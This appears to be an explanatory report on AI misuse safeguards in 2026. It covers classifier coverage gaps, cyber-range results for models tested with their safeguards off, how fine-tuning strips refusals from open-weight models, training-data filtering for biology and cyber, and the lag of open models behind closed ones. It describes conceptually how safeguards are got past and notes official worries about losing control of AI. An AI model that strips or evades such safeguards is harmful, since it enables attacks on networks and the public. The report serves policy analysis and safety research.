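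An invented example shows why coverage can matter more than accuracy. A classifier stops 99% of attacks but doesn't run on 2% of the traffic. If attacks are spread evenly, the share that gets through is

0.98 × 1% + 2% ≈ 3%

If the developer improves the classifier until it stops 99.9% of the attacks it checks, about 2.1% of all attacks still get through, nearly all of them where the classifier doesn't run. If attackers know about the gap and attack only through it, every attack gets through. Outside tests such as FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's can't detect a gap like Anthropic's, because they test only the service that the public uses.

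### What the filters hold back

On December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which shows what the strongest cyber filters now have to protect. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which models carry out attacks. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the institute did not plant a weak route for models to find.

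The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

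The test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company in several ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, and the institute had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do.

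These results don't measure how well OpenAI's filters work, since the filters were off, but they show that a filter failure would now be much more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. Someone who broke its filters then would have got a model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while someone who broke GPT-6.2 Astra's might get one that can take over a similar network for less than $200. If Astra's filters were only as strong as Sol's, they would therefore not have kept pace with its capabilities.

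In September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. It's impossible to tell whether any improvement in the filter matches the rise in danger, because a change from no successes to success in every completed run can't be expressed as a ratio.

The length of these attacks gives defenders some advantage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens over more than 15 hours. Someone misusing the public model in this way would need a jailbreak that kept working throughout, and OpenAI's monitors would have many chances to detect it. That advantage shrinks as models get faster, and the median time fell by almost two-thirds between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

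After the institute's tests, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests. Thesis9 reports that only approved security professionals can use a version with fewer refusals, through OpenAI's trusted access programme, Daybreak, and that OpenAI still monitors their use.

OpenAI described its wider approach on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research it keeps models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what they can reach. When its own staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. It adds protection against public misuse when it releases the model externally, and it has procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing them. Safety filters are thus one step in a longer sequence, much of which deals with what a model might do by itself. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, tens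 of thousands of outsiders were using models under a setting meant for internal work, which shows the risk of dividing protection by stage.

### Official judgements in November

British officials and politicians were pessimistic about safeguards by then. On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee lists the gaps it sees in current arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. FAR.AI and Gray Swan provide some independent checking, but only of services they can access.

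On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published it the next day. The institute wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the passage.

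Beyond filters, the institute was also worried about AI companies using AI to build their next models, and about whether people could continue to oversee and control such systems. A perfect filter against misuse would not solve those problems. The institute also said it remained "highly uncertain" about its main conclusion, that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. The letter therefore does not establish that filters have failed or will fail. Its point about missing evidence does apply to filters, because even the best results from 2026 come from particular attacks on existing models.

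Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That count doesn't show whether the attackers got past a filter or used a model that had none.

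## 2025 to 2026: models whose weights anyone can download

The safeguards on hosted services vary a lot, but they all depend on the developer running the model. Companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China instead publish their models' weights (the trained parameters). Most of the safeguards around Claude or GPT models would stop working if their developers did the same.

### Why hosted filters do not carry over

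Someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model can leave out the developer's classifier. The developer also never sees the requests and has no account to review or ban.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make refusal training permanent and reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid them. A step is one update of the model's parameters, so this is a tiny amount of work compared with the original training.

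The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters, Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of the model for everyone. A company that finds a similar problem in an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

Attackers may not have to remove a model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not block work on exploits or other offensive cyber operations. AISI had met little resistance from two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

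The size of the largest models limits who can run them privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. Most people would therefore rent access from a company that hosts the model, and that company could add its own classifier. But a blocked user can switch to another host, and a well-funded group can buy or rent the hardware.

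### Removing dangerous material before training

If users can remove every safeguard added later, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested this idea for biology.

They filtered the training text in two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as containing dangerous knowledge. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

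The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For another, they used a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two listed terms, about 8% of the main training text. For a third, they used the same strict filter for most of the training but added the classifier in the final stage to keep more harmless scientific text.

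O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. The questions are harmless but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on them, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models also substantially resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Someone trying to restore the knowledge would therefore need a lot of specialist text, whereas removing a refusal takes little material of any kind. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so retraining would cost much less than building a new model.

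The protection failed when the prompt contained the missing information, for example from a search tool, because a filtered model can still reason about dangerous facts it is given. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this weakness. But nothing the researchers tested withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the information.

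This weakness matters more for the models of 2026, because many of them can search the web by themselves. Filtering may do little to withhold knowledge that a search can find. In 2024, OpenAI found that such knowledge included detailed instructions for some dangerous work. Filtering is more useful for facts that are hard to find or that a novice wouldn't know to look for.

The models in the study were also small and weak. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the biology questions, which have four possible answers each. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. These experiments can't rule out that a much stronger model could work out some of the missing facts from the related science it was allowed to learn.

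The result on unrelated abilities also doesn't show how much less useful filtering would make a model to biologists. A filter that removes documents for mentioning pathogens will remove a lot of ordinary medicine and virology. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology classifier two months after release and make exceptions for verified researchers. To make similar changes, the developer of a model trained on filtered data would have to train it again or keep a second version for trusted users.

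### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the strongest in the world. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later training that improves performance on particular kinds of task. As Moonshot increased this training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

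*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model. The company thought the skill came from some security material in the general text used midway through training and some security practice tasks in the final stage. Before the open release, it removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and it measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

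| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without the cuts scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the released version still scored 47.7 points higher, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The released model succeeded on this test almost 90% as often as the unfiltered one.

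Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models could do, which is more modest than making the model safe. It succeeded on this test, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the unfiltered one would have scored above it. This standard has the same drawback as Anthropic's rule for finding software flaws, since each company's limit depends on what its competitors have already released.

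A later test was less favourable to Moonshot. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Even after the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro seems able to carry out more advanced long, multi-step attacks than earlier freely available models.

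### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

The two attempts at filtering had very different results, partly because they targeted different things. Many dangerous facts in biology come from experiments. If only a few papers report how a certain mutation affects a virus, a model trained without those papers may be unable to infer the effect. Removing them doesn't make the model less useful to most users.

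Writing an exploit depends much more on general skill. The model has to follow what a program does, notice where its author made a wrong assumption, and test ideas until one works. Programmers need the same abilities to find and fix ordinary bugs. Even if a developer removed every document about hacking from the training data, a model that is good at programming would still have most of the skills it needs to write exploits.

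Moonshot's test was also well suited to measuring skill. It gave the model the source code and a hint, so the model had less need to remember anything about the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard failed in a similar situation, where the model lacked the knowledge but could use information it was given.

The comparison leaves open whether filtering can work for cybersecurity. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3 and filtered only the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training text from the beginning. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so filtering the later stages was unlikely to bring the score below that. A developer that filtered all of the training text might get a larger reduction, though its model would probably also lose some coding ability.

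Some work in biology also takes general scientific reasoning, such as working out why an experiment failed. Filtering will probably work less well on such tasks than on the multiple-choice questions, most of which test specific knowledge.

### How far open-weight models trail

Safeguards on open-weight models are weak, so it matters how long these models take to catch up with the leading closed ones. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used other organisations' data to estimate the gap in general capabilities at four to eight months, and said the gap had narrowed over two years.

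In July 2026 the institute published its own estimate for cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases. It uses 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and longer attacks on cyber ranges. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

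| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The first three rows show AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The last row is from the December test and shows the time between June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5, and November, when Moonshot published the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

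These figures describe the best open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the leading closed model even when it came out. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it used only a few ranges. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

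A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, leading closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as they could four months earlier, and about 2.8 times as long as they could seven months earlier. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the leading US models reached step 28.5 of a simulated attack on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 averaged step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11.

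But an open-weight model can be dangerous even if other models are more capable. The two agencies judged that Kimi K3 was already "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

### The adaptation buffer

AISI regards the gap as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. A more general term is the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available without safeguards. A filter on a leading model can keep a dangerous capability from most people only during this time.

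Suppose that a filter on the leading model holds for F months before a way around it becomes widely available, and that a comparable open-weight model comes out after G months. The filter then delays wide access by whichever is shorter:

delay = min(F, G)

| How long the filter holds | Delay if the gap is 4 months | Delay if the gap is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
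| 1 year | 4 months | 7 months |
| Indefinitely | 4 months | 7 months |

Making a filter last three months instead of a week therefore helps a lot, but extending that from one year to ten adds no protection for that capability. The stronger filter could still protect the next model. A developer that keeps releasing better models behind good filters in effect protects only the newest abilities, those that appeared in roughly the last four to seven months.

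The formula understates the value of filters because it counts a broken filter as equivalent to an open release. A developer can repair a filter and ban people who exploit its weakness, but no one can do either with a downloaded model. A filter might also lengthen the gap if it stops other developers from training their models on the leading model's answers.

Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 behind filters, came out in June 2026. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on the three ranges. Even if Fable 5's filters had never failed, they could have provided a buffer of only about five months before this level of ability became widely available. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had roughly two months more to prepare, because they had been using Mythos Preview since April.

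OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities "Critical" in September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps of spring 2026, though Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come close.

### Whether a few months are enough

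The delay can be valuable because it lets defenders use the leading models first. In an invented example, a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with trusted access can repair 150 a month. Defenders will have repaired about 75 flaws if attackers get the same ability after two weeks, and 750 if attackers get it after five months. With the five-month delay, the filter prevents a lot of harm even though it eventually becomes irrelevant.

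Time also helps organisations without access to the leading models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged them to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. These measures protect against many kinds of attack, so they will still be useful when the next model is released.

Those who think the delay is too short can cite the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November 2026 report, which noted that discovering flaws protects essential services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the repairs. A software company may publish a repair within days, but a hospital or water company may run the old version for years. In the invented example, attackers could still use many of the 750 repaired flaws against organisations that hadn't updated.

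Low prices make this worse because attackers can afford to try many more targets. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on the 32-step attack, but that may not matter for easier targets.

The delay is probably useful in cybersecurity, where the best-prepared organisations can do a lot in five months. It is less clear that it would be enough in biology. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other subjects, so the gap in biology may be longer or shorter. But developing a vaccine normally takes years, so if a model made it much easier to produce a dangerous pathogen, a delay of seven months would leave most of the necessary preparation undone. Filtering training data is therefore more attractive in biology, where it also seems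 to work better.

### Benefits of open release and proposals to control it

Publishing the weights has benefits, some of which address complaints about filtered services. A business can run the model on its own computers and keep its code or research confidential, whereas Anthropic keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. The model also can't change or disappear without warning, the way Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days in June 2026. Users can adapt the model to specialised work, and it often costs much less to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and the equivalent of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

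Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that it is better for such capabilities to spread gradually. Without open weights, a small security team that can't get into a trusted access programme might have no model that will do the work. Some safety research also depends on having the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that other researchers could study the effects of removing text from the training data.

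AISI accepts these benefits but points out that release is permanent. The House of Commons committee shared this concern. It listed "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and called for stronger safeguards. It also wants developers to provide evidence of safety before release, and the government to have the power to restrict or halt a model's use. For open-weight models, the evidence matters more than the power, because the government can't recall copies once the weights are public. It can only order a company to stop offering a hosted model, as the US government in effect did with Fable 5.

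The committee also suggests placing a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and making it a crime to misuse models to cause harm. A criminal law would apply to people in Britain whichever model they used. A duty on developers would be harder to enforce, because most companies that build the most advanced models, open or closed, are based in the United States or China. The committee therefore wants an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.
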